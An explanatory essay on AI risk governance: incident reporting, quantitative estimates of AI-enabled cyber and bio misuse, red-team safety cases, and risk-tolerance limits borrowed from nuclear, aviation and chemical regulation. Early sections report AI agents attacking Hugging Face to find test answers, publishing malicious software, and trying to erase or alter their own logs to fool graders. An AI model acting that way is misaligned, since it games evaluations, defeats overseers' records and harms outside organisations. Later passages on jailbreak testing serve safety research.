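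The easiest way to protect everyday work is to make changes reversible. If a system copies every file before an agent changes it, people can recover from a deletion in an afternoon instead of losing a business. Lemkin got his database back this way. But people can undo changes only on systems they control. The public registry removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it and one had exposed a security company's passwords. Requiring confirmation is therefore most valuable for actions that affect outside systems or people, such as publishing, sending and paying.

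### Reporting what went wrong

Other developers can avoid repeating a mistake only if they hear about it. Anthropic began searching for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found them within two days. It described its approach as blameless, meaning it looked for causes to fix rather than people to punish.

Reports need reliable records. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their own logs to fool the automatic graders, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The company has since recommended storing such records where nobody can change them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

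Companies still decide most of what outsiders learn. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the warnings in May and June, when people could most easily have prevented the attack. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

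Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what they would rather hide, but they also make it riskier to write a frank report. American aviation has reduced this problem since 1976 by having NASA collect reports of errors. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless they caused an accident. A similar arrangement for AI would cover near misses like the one on 27 June, when the agents had not yet harmed anybody outside the company.

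## How is risk estimated before and after safeguards?

To estimate the risk of people misusing an AI model, analysts consider one kind of attack at a time. They estimate how many people will try it, how often they will try, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do, then multiply these estimates together. They repeat the calculation for attackers without AI, attackers with a model's full help, and attackers who have to get past its safeguards. Most of the inputs are expert judgements, and estimates of the same risk can differ more than tenfold.

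Estimating risk before and after safeguards is new for AI. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that some developers and outside researchers had begun exploring how to estimate residual risk from tests of safeguards. Developers more commonly test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level of ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company working this way never measures the risk, so it can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient.

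### A ransomware gang, stage by stage

Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In one, a ransomware gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands around $100,000.

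Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", groups that use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this kind, which left 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That left about nine, which they rounded to ten. Different assumptions at each step gave a range of 1 to 40.

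They estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. The middle estimates for the number of gangs and the attempts per gang give a total of 2,000 attempts a year. The two lowest give 75, and the two highest give 20,000. Nobody has yet estimated whether any of these attempts succeed.

The next step is to split the attack into stages. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, so the chance of success for the whole attack is

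chance of success = chance of stage 1 × chance of stage 2 after succeeding at stage 1 × …

The chance of success at each stage depends on success at the stage before. A gang that can get into a network is probably better than average at moving through it, so multiplying each stage's average success rate across all gangs would underestimate the overall chance of success.

The table shows how the calculation works. The numbers of gangs and attempts without AI are Murray and colleagues' middle estimates, and all the other figures are hypothetical. In the last column, the safeguards stop four gangs in five from getting the model's help.

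| | Without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 3 with the model's help, 8 without |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 | 250 with help, 200 without |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% | As in the other columns |
| Chance of then controlling the network | 30% | 40% | As in the other columns |
| Chance of then stealing and encrypting data | 50% | 60% | As in the other columns |
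| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 6% | 6% with help, 3% without |
| Successful attacks per year | 60 | 225 | 45 + 48 = 93 |
| Yearly harm at $1 million per attack | $60 million | $225 million | $93 million |

In this example, AI raises no single factor by more than 50%, but the harm nearly quadruples because the increases multiply. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimated each of the five factors by 20% would overestimate the harm by about 150%.

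The safeguards remove 80% of the harm that AI added but only 59% of the total, because eight gangs carry on without the model. Anyone who reports a safeguard's effectiveness therefore has to specify whether the figure refers to total or marginal risk. Even perfect safeguards on a model would still leave the $60 million of harm that the gangs would do anyway.

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculations because reports suggested that determined attackers could get around most of them. They propose adding a factor later for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Some models have become much harder to jailbreak than others, so that factor now matters a great deal and will differ between companies.

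### Asking experts what AI changes

Records of past attacks can supply some of the figures for a world without AI, but not for models that criminals have barely used or that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues asked experts to predict the effect of AI from its performance on two hacking tests. For each factor, each expert considered an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

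A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

This takes a lot of work. The small-company ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. When they tried both methods on the ransomware model, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger.

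Based on the simulated experts' answers, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates. This excluded the most harmful possibilities and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

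### The chance of an epidemic

In biology, the attacks that matter most have hardly ever happened, so experts have even less evidence to base estimates on. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

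According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to about 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of gene-synthesis orders.

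These are small chances of a very large harm. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, they would mean an average of 300, 1,500 and 400 deaths a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 3%, 14% and 4%.

The two protective measures together remove roughly nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Screening would stop some attackers who had jailbroken a model or never used one, so this figure does not measure how effective safeguards on models are by themselves. Respondents also disagreed, which the medians don't show, and the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

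The survey covers the whole path from intention to epidemic, including how many people would try and how well public health services would respond, which no experiment could do. But it collects opinions about a rare event, and nobody will be able to check most of them. For example, 2028 would be almost as likely to pass without an epidemic if the risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.3%.

### A trial with 153 novices

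Researchers can test some of the links in the path. AI models outperform experts on several written tests of biological problem-solving, but these tests don't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The actual product was a common laboratory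 virus carrying a gene that makes cells glow green. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference chance could easily explain. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

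AI users also got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the main outcome, the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

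Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, but they couldn't ask another person for help or study at home. They used models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic's later judgement about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons concerns a much stronger model, so the trial doesn't contradict it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in the result, helped fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over its design.

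The 1.4-fold increase in the trial and the fivefold increase in the survey are estimates of different things. The trial measured how much existing models helped beginners with certain tasks, while survey respondents estimated how more capable models would change the chance of an epidemic.

The trial gives a reason to treat such forecasts with caution. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but they misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the superforecasters were more accurate than the biologists, and most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing the results.

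They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold increase in success, the risk of an outbreak would only double. That is reasonable if laboratory skill is the main obstacle for only some attackers. For example, if those attackers account for a quarter of the risk and become five times as likely to succeed, the total risk doubles (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

### From testers' hours to residual risk

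A developer that wants to release a dangerous model also has to estimate how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't seriously help with misuse, so it needs no special protection. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that the safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

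*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out a control case for a hypothetical developer. As described earlier, its testers measure how long it takes to extract harmful answers. Clymer and colleagues then convert that time into risk. Time that an attacker spends getting past safeguards is time he can't spend on the weapon, and many attackers will give up before they finish. In their model,

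yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. The integral is the average chance of success across all the attackers.

Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon. Nine of them spend three months trying, and one spends nine months. With a model that has no safeguards, each person's chance of success is 0.1% after one month, 1% after three and 4% after nine. If safeguards make attackers spend two months out of every three evading them, the nine-month attempt includes only three months of progress, so its chance of success falls from 4% to 1%. Each three-month attempt includes only one month of progress, so its chance falls from 1% to 0.1%.

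| | Without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each of the nine (three months) | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success for the persistent one (nine months) | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes | 1 in 105 years | 1 in 8 years | 1 in 53 years |

All these figures are hypothetical. Safeguards that triple the time needed cut the risk by almost a factor of seven, because the chance of success rises faster than the time invested. They also raise the one persistent attacker's share of the risk from about 31% to more than half. A developer whose testers give up after a week would learn little about this attacker, who accounts for most of the remaining risk.

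The testers therefore have to be at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards and pay them well for success. The developer would test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts find fewer jailbreaks. Rather than ban the testers, it would tell them when they would have been banned, then add the time a second team needs to get a new account to the testers' own time.

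This kind of estimate can go out of date in a day. The model treats attempts as independent, but once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, every attacker can use it. In the example, the risk would climb back towards 1 success in 8 years. Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test after release and giving the developer a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, which uses illustrative figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. The method protects less against harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

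Clymer and colleagues consider the threat from a novice working alone with less than $30,000. A safety case for that attacker might be convincing but still not apply to a criminal gang or a state.

### How many failed attacks are enough?

A test in which nobody breaks the safeguards doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for n gives approximately

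n = 3 / p

To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is about three divided by the failure limit. A limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 trials, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If the safeguard fails once, the number needed for the 0.1% limit rises to about 4,700.

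The harder problem is getting independent trials. Suppose 30 testers make 100 attempts each. If they try something new every time, the test provides 3,000 independent trials. If each tester only rewords one idea, the number is closer to 30, and the rule of three then gives a limit of 10%.

Statisticians can adjust for cases in between. If each tester makes m attempts, and r is the correlation between the results of one tester's attempts, the equivalent number of independent trials is

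n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 30 people make 100 attempts each, and the correlation between one person's attempts is only 0.1, the 3,000 failed attempts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. A developer that reports hundreds of thousands of failed attempts should therefore also report how many people made them and how varied their methods were.

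The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, which attackers' attempts aren't, and that future attempts will resemble the tests. It is therefore more reliable for accidents than for attacks. Even the best red-team results can't establish a very low failure rate by themselves, so the developer also needs an argument about how the safeguards work. Weapons designers needed a similar argument because they couldn't crash a million bombs to measure the failure rate.

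### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics object that a figure such as 1.5% is an opinion that looks like a measurement. Murray and colleagues' study shows how rough expert opinions can be. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another expected AI to have the same effect regardless of how difficult a hacking task it could solve. Running such answers through thousands of simulations produces a chart that looks much more precise than the opinions behind it.

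There is also little data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI biorisk were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods. The laboratory trial has since improved the evidence, but only on one part of the problem. In cybersecurity, criminals don't publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks, so even estimates of the risk without AI are uncertain.

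The data are better for common mistakes. If Anthropic's 141,006 test runs were independent, the six attacks on real organisations would put the true rate between about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 11,000. That range is much narrower than for any attack described here. But several of the runs shared the same faulty setup, so the real uncertainty is larger. A catastrophic mistake would also be far rarer than these six attacks.

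A more serious difficulty is that an estimate of total risk covers only the routes somebody thought of, and no amount of data about familiar attacks reveals the others. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios with historical precedents and removed any that seemed unrealistic, which made the work manageable but left out new kinds of attack. They say that truly novel threats would need a different method. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, a scenario that probably nobody had listed.

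In November 2026 two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both long sceptical of predictions of environmental catastrophe, urged readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They accept that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI, but object to scenarios that skip the practical obstacles. They point to a 2025 RAND study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war, partly because there aren't enough warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. They ask why an AI system that could take over factories to make the gas couldn't also make more warheads.

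That criticism of the scenario is fair, and it applies even more to people who give a single probability of doom without showing how they got it. It is less damaging to a model that lists its stages, because readers can see exactly which assumption to dispute. Someone who doubts that there are ten ransomware gangs of the kind described can replace the ten with a two and see how the estimate changes. Murray and colleagues give this as their main reason for publishing uncertain figures. Experts who only call a risk "high" or "moderate" may not discover that they disagree.

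Deciding whether to release an AI model involves assumptions about its risk, even if nobody estimates it. If a company believes its safeguards are 99% effective and releases a model under a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, it is implicitly assuming that the inherent risk is at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator that bans the same model is assuming that the risk is higher, that the safeguards are worse, or that the limit should be lower. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none, but they warn against relying on one whose conclusion depends heavily on its details.

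A developer can change the inputs to a risk estimate and see whether the decision changes. In the weapons example, the estimate with safeguards was 1 success in 53 years. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 years, the model would fail even if the estimate were ten times too high, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the limit were 1 in 40 years, the model would pass, but a true risk just a third higher than the estimate would put it over the limit. The developer would then need better evidence or a larger safety margin before release.

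## How do other hazardous industries decide how much risk is too much?

Regulators in other hazardous industries usually limit the yearly chance that a company's activities will kill any one person. They also make the company reduce the risk below that limit until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In Britain, the usual limit for someone living near a hazardous plant is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Science can't determine such a limit, so people have looked for one by studying the risks a society already accepts, asking its members, and comparing the available options.

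A risk below the limit is tolerable, which is a weaker standard than acceptable. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes tolerating a risk as living with it for some benefit, while expecting somebody to control it and reduce it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people would take more or less as it is.

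### Risks people already take

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using a society's behaviour to estimate how much risk it tolerates. He reasoned that if people have lived for decades with the deaths that cars and power stations cause, they have probably reached a rough balance between those deaths and the benefits. He compared the risk of death per hour with the estimated benefit for a range of activities. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as power generation.

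Dutch engineers have used similar reasoning to propose limits. The method described in *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a TU Delft textbook, starts from a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000, roughly a young man's risk of dying in traffic. Engineers multiply this by 100 for mountain climbing, which people do by choice, and by 0.01 for a factory that somebody else has built nearby, which gives the factory a limit of 1 in a million.

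The method assumes that people knew the risks and had a real choice. A miner may take a dangerous job because his town offers no other, and a family may not know what the plant down the road stores. The method also needs years of statistics, which nobody has for AI-assisted attacks. Starr's distinction is still useful, because someone who dies in an epidemic started with a model's help may never have used a model. That puts the risk at the strict end of the Dutch scale.

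### Asking people

Otway and Cohen (1975) observe in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on Starr, that the alternative to recorded statistics is a survey. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published one in 1978. They asked 76 people in Oregon about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, and how safe each ought to be. The respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that people had accepted them.

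Like Starr's statistics, the answers showed more tolerance for voluntary risks. They also showed more for familiar and controllable ones. Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the variation in how people saw the hazards. HSE suggests that people in Britain seem more willing to tolerate sudden death from electricity at home, which killed about 40 people a year, than something more insidious, such as poisoning. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a British report on "dread risks", says it is well known that people fear some causes of early death considerably more than others.

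It is less clear that limits should follow those fears. A regulator who spends more to prevent a dreaded death than an ordinary one will save fewer lives with the same money. Survey respondents also don't have to pay for the safety they ask for. But unfamiliarity is often a good reason for caution, because risk estimates for a new hazard are more likely to be wrong. A weapon made with an AI model's help would be both dreaded and unfamiliar, so a limit based on a survey would probably be strict.

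### Comparing the options

In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and four co-authors argued that people choose between options rather than accepting risks in themselves. Someone who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has decided only that the operation is better than the disease. If a tablet worked equally well, she would refuse the same operation at the same risk. Cole and Withey, in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981), also doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold.

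An AI developer has several options too. Suppose releasing a model to everyone carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of disaster, while releasing it only to vetted users carries a 1 in 1,000,000 risk and keeps most of the benefit. Both releases would meet a limit of 1 in 50,000. A developer who checked only the limit might release the model to everyone, even though restricting it to vetted users would remove nine-tenths of the risk while giving up little of the benefit.

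British regulators use both a fixed limit on individual risk and a comparison of total costs and benefits. The comparison alone sets no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear, so it can justify almost any risk to a few people if enough others gain. HSE objects to relying on it alone for this reason. With only a fixed limit, a company just below the limit has no reason to make cheap improvements.

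### The British bands

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) takes a scheme that HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extends it to other industries. The scheme divides risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
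| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines, to be applied with common sense. The duty in the middle band, to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), comes from British law. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that a company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The courts have never set an exact threshold for gross disproportion. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten between the cost of a measure and its safety benefit.

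Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would kill 50 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new barrier would halve that chance for 20 years, saving 0.05 lives on average (50 × 1/20,000 × 20). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, the barrier's benefit is about £82,500. If the company must spend up to ten times the benefit, or £825,000, it has to install a barrier that costs £500,000 but can refuse one that costs £2 million.

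In practice this duty matters more than the upper limit. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 15,000 for those in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also expects every company to follow established good practice, whatever its own risk estimate. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the company can't leave it off just because it estimates that accidents are unlikely. A similar rule for AI would require developers to use proven safeguards even if they estimated that the risk was low.

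A low average risk doesn't always satisfy HSE either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a much higher risk than average.

HSE is also stricter when a risk is cheaper to avoid. It advises against most new housing where the yearly risk of death from a nearby chemical plant would exceed 1 in 100,000, although the upper limit for the public is ten times higher. Refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours. Similarly, withholding an unreleased AI model costs less than recalling it from customers who depend on it, so there is a good case for a stricter limit before release than after.

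The United States may drop a similar duty for radiation. In July 2026 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new rules. According to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), they would remove requirements to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said the rules, if adopted, would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC (2026) said the proposal "reaffirms current safety standards". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) objected that it would let workers and the public receive more radiation to save the industry money (quoted in UCS, *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, 2026).

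Both can be right, because a company that no longer has to do better than the limit can let exposure rise without exceeding it. British construction could become about 21 times as deadly before it reached the limit for workers.

### Reactors, aircraft and railways

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals that compare the risks from nuclear power plants with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal is that the risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

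If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the NRC's first goal allows a yearly risk of death from reactor accidents of 1 in 2 million. Because the goal is tied to other risks, it would, oddly, allow more dangerous reactors if roads became more dangerous. The NRC issued the goals as a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced how it decides whether to require improvements at existing plants.

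Aviation regulators limit how likely equipment is to fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

That figure came from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a plane might have about 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and allowed each a hundredth of that system-failure rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

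France requires new railway and metro systems to be, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a rule that needs no numerical risk limit. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, covers this rule, known by its French initials as GAME, in a review of risk criteria. The rule is easy to explain and stops safety from getting worse, but it assumes the old system was safe enough. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, find that rules accepting whatever the best current technology achieves rest on a similar assumption, that people should go on accepting the risks they have implicitly accepted so far.

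### When one accident kills many people

Limits on the risk to each person don't control how many people die in total. TU Delft's chapter gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, they will cause one death per century on average. If it sells 10 million, they will cause 100 deaths a year, although each car is no less safe.

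People may also react differently to 100 deaths in one accident than to 100 deaths in separate accidents. Regulators therefore use F–N curves, which plot the combined yearly frequency, F, of all accidents that would kill at least N people. The curve never rises as N increases, because any accident that kills at least 500 people also kills at least 50.

The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a plant meets the limit if its whole curve stays on or below the line. The usual formula for the line is

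F = C / N^α

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which gives large disasters extra weight.

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. This fixes one point on the line. If α is 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for 500 deaths is 0.01/500, or 1 in 50,000 a year. If α is 2, C is 50²/5,000, or 0.5, and the limit for 500 deaths is 0.5/500², or 1 in 500,000 a year. The table compares these lines with the Dutch line for hazardous installations, where C is 0.001 and α is 2.

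| Deaths in one accident | British limit, α = 1 | British limit, α = 2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 billion |

The choice of slope can decide whether a plant may operate. Suppose a plant has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a fire that would kill 60 people, and 1 in 100,000 of an explosion that would kill 600. The yearly chance of an accident with 60 or more deaths is the sum of the two, about 1 in 9,100, which is within both British lines. For 600 deaths, the plant passes under the proportional line, which allows 1 in 60,000, but fails by a factor of about seven under the steeper line, which allows only 1 in 720,000.

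HSE's withdrawn guidance for inspectors assumed the proportional line and noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis, points out that the Netherlands gives large accidents extra weight in its criteria for industrial sites but counts every death equally in its cost-benefit studies of flood defences.

Counting deaths equally saves the most lives for a given budget, so the steeper line needs a reason. One is that a very large disaster can cause harm that the initial death count leaves out, for example by overwhelming hospitals that would have saved other patients. This applies much more to an epidemic than to a factory fire. Public dislike of disasters is another reason, but a fairly weak one.

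The Dutch line is also much stricter than the British limit, by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths. This is partly because Dutch authorities can approve a plant above the line if they give reasons, and partly because the British limit came from a political decision about plants that already existed. HSE based it on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

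### Setting limits without an accident record

Aviation regulators could derive their limit of one in a billion per flight hour from past accidents, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. A developer also couldn't show by testing alone that a model met such a limit, because by the rule of three that would take the equivalent of about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft makers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts and show that several would have to fail together. AI developers can't do the same, because nobody can list a model's parts and look up how often each one fails.

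In the nuclear industry too, experience of rare, severe accidents is usually limited and risk estimates are more uncertain, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation acknowledges. It still sets targets for these accidents, including one for accidents that could kill 100 or more people. A regulator can therefore set a limit for AI developers without an accident record, although the lack of one makes it harder to show that a developer has met the limit.

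Waiting for a record of accidents would mean waiting for people to die, as other industries have often done. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976.

### Attackers don't fail at random

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, doesn't apply these numerical methods to sabotage or theft. It says such threats come from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions can't be estimated the way many safety risks can. Instead, it considers the government's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how much harm an attack could do.

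This severely limits the analogy, because much of the concern about dangerous AI abilities is that people will misuse them. Numerical limits are more suited to ordinary mistakes, so nuclear security may be a better model for misuse than nuclear safety. A regulator would specify the attackers that a developer must be able to stop, then have people with similar skills and resources test the defences. RAND's scale for protecting model weights already works roughly like this.

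A regulator that specifies which attackers to protect against still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. If it requires protection against criminal gangs but not against states, it has accepted the risk from states, whether or not it has quantified that risk.

### One model, many uses and many countries

HSE can assess everything inside a chemical plant's fence as one activity. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, so a regulator would have to decide whether a limit applies to each model, each company or all of them together. If 20 developers each just met a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of at least one of their models causing a disaster would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch method in TU Delft's chapter avoids this by starting with a national limit and dividing it among the installations. An AI regulator could try the same, but it would have to revise everyone's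 share whenever a new developer appeared, and it could not count the copies of an open-weight model.

The British limit also gives strange results at the scale of an epidemic. Scaled in proportion to an event that kills 100,000 people, it would allow a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the existing risk of a human-caused epidemic that large at 0.3% a year, before any increase from more capable AI. That is already about 30,000 times the limit, so no safeguard on a model could bring the total risk down to it.

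A regulator could apply the limit only to the risk that AI adds, but it would still be using a number that ministers accepted for a group of industrial sites beside the Thames. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different hazards, such as burst dams and crowds in stadiums, so a limit for AI would need its own justification.

Individual limits have a similar problem. A 1 in a million yearly risk of death is broadly acceptable for a person who lives near a British factory. If an AI model imposed the same risk on all 8 billion people, it would kill an average of 8,000 a year. British ministers answered to the people of Canvey Island, but most of these victims would live in countries that had no say in the model's release.

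Nuclear accidents and air travel cross borders too, and international bodies set standards for both. But Behrens and Özcan note that many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are not binding and leave the detailed limits to each country. A country with strict limits for AI could still suffer an epidemic that began with a model released in another country.

### A technology that changes every few months

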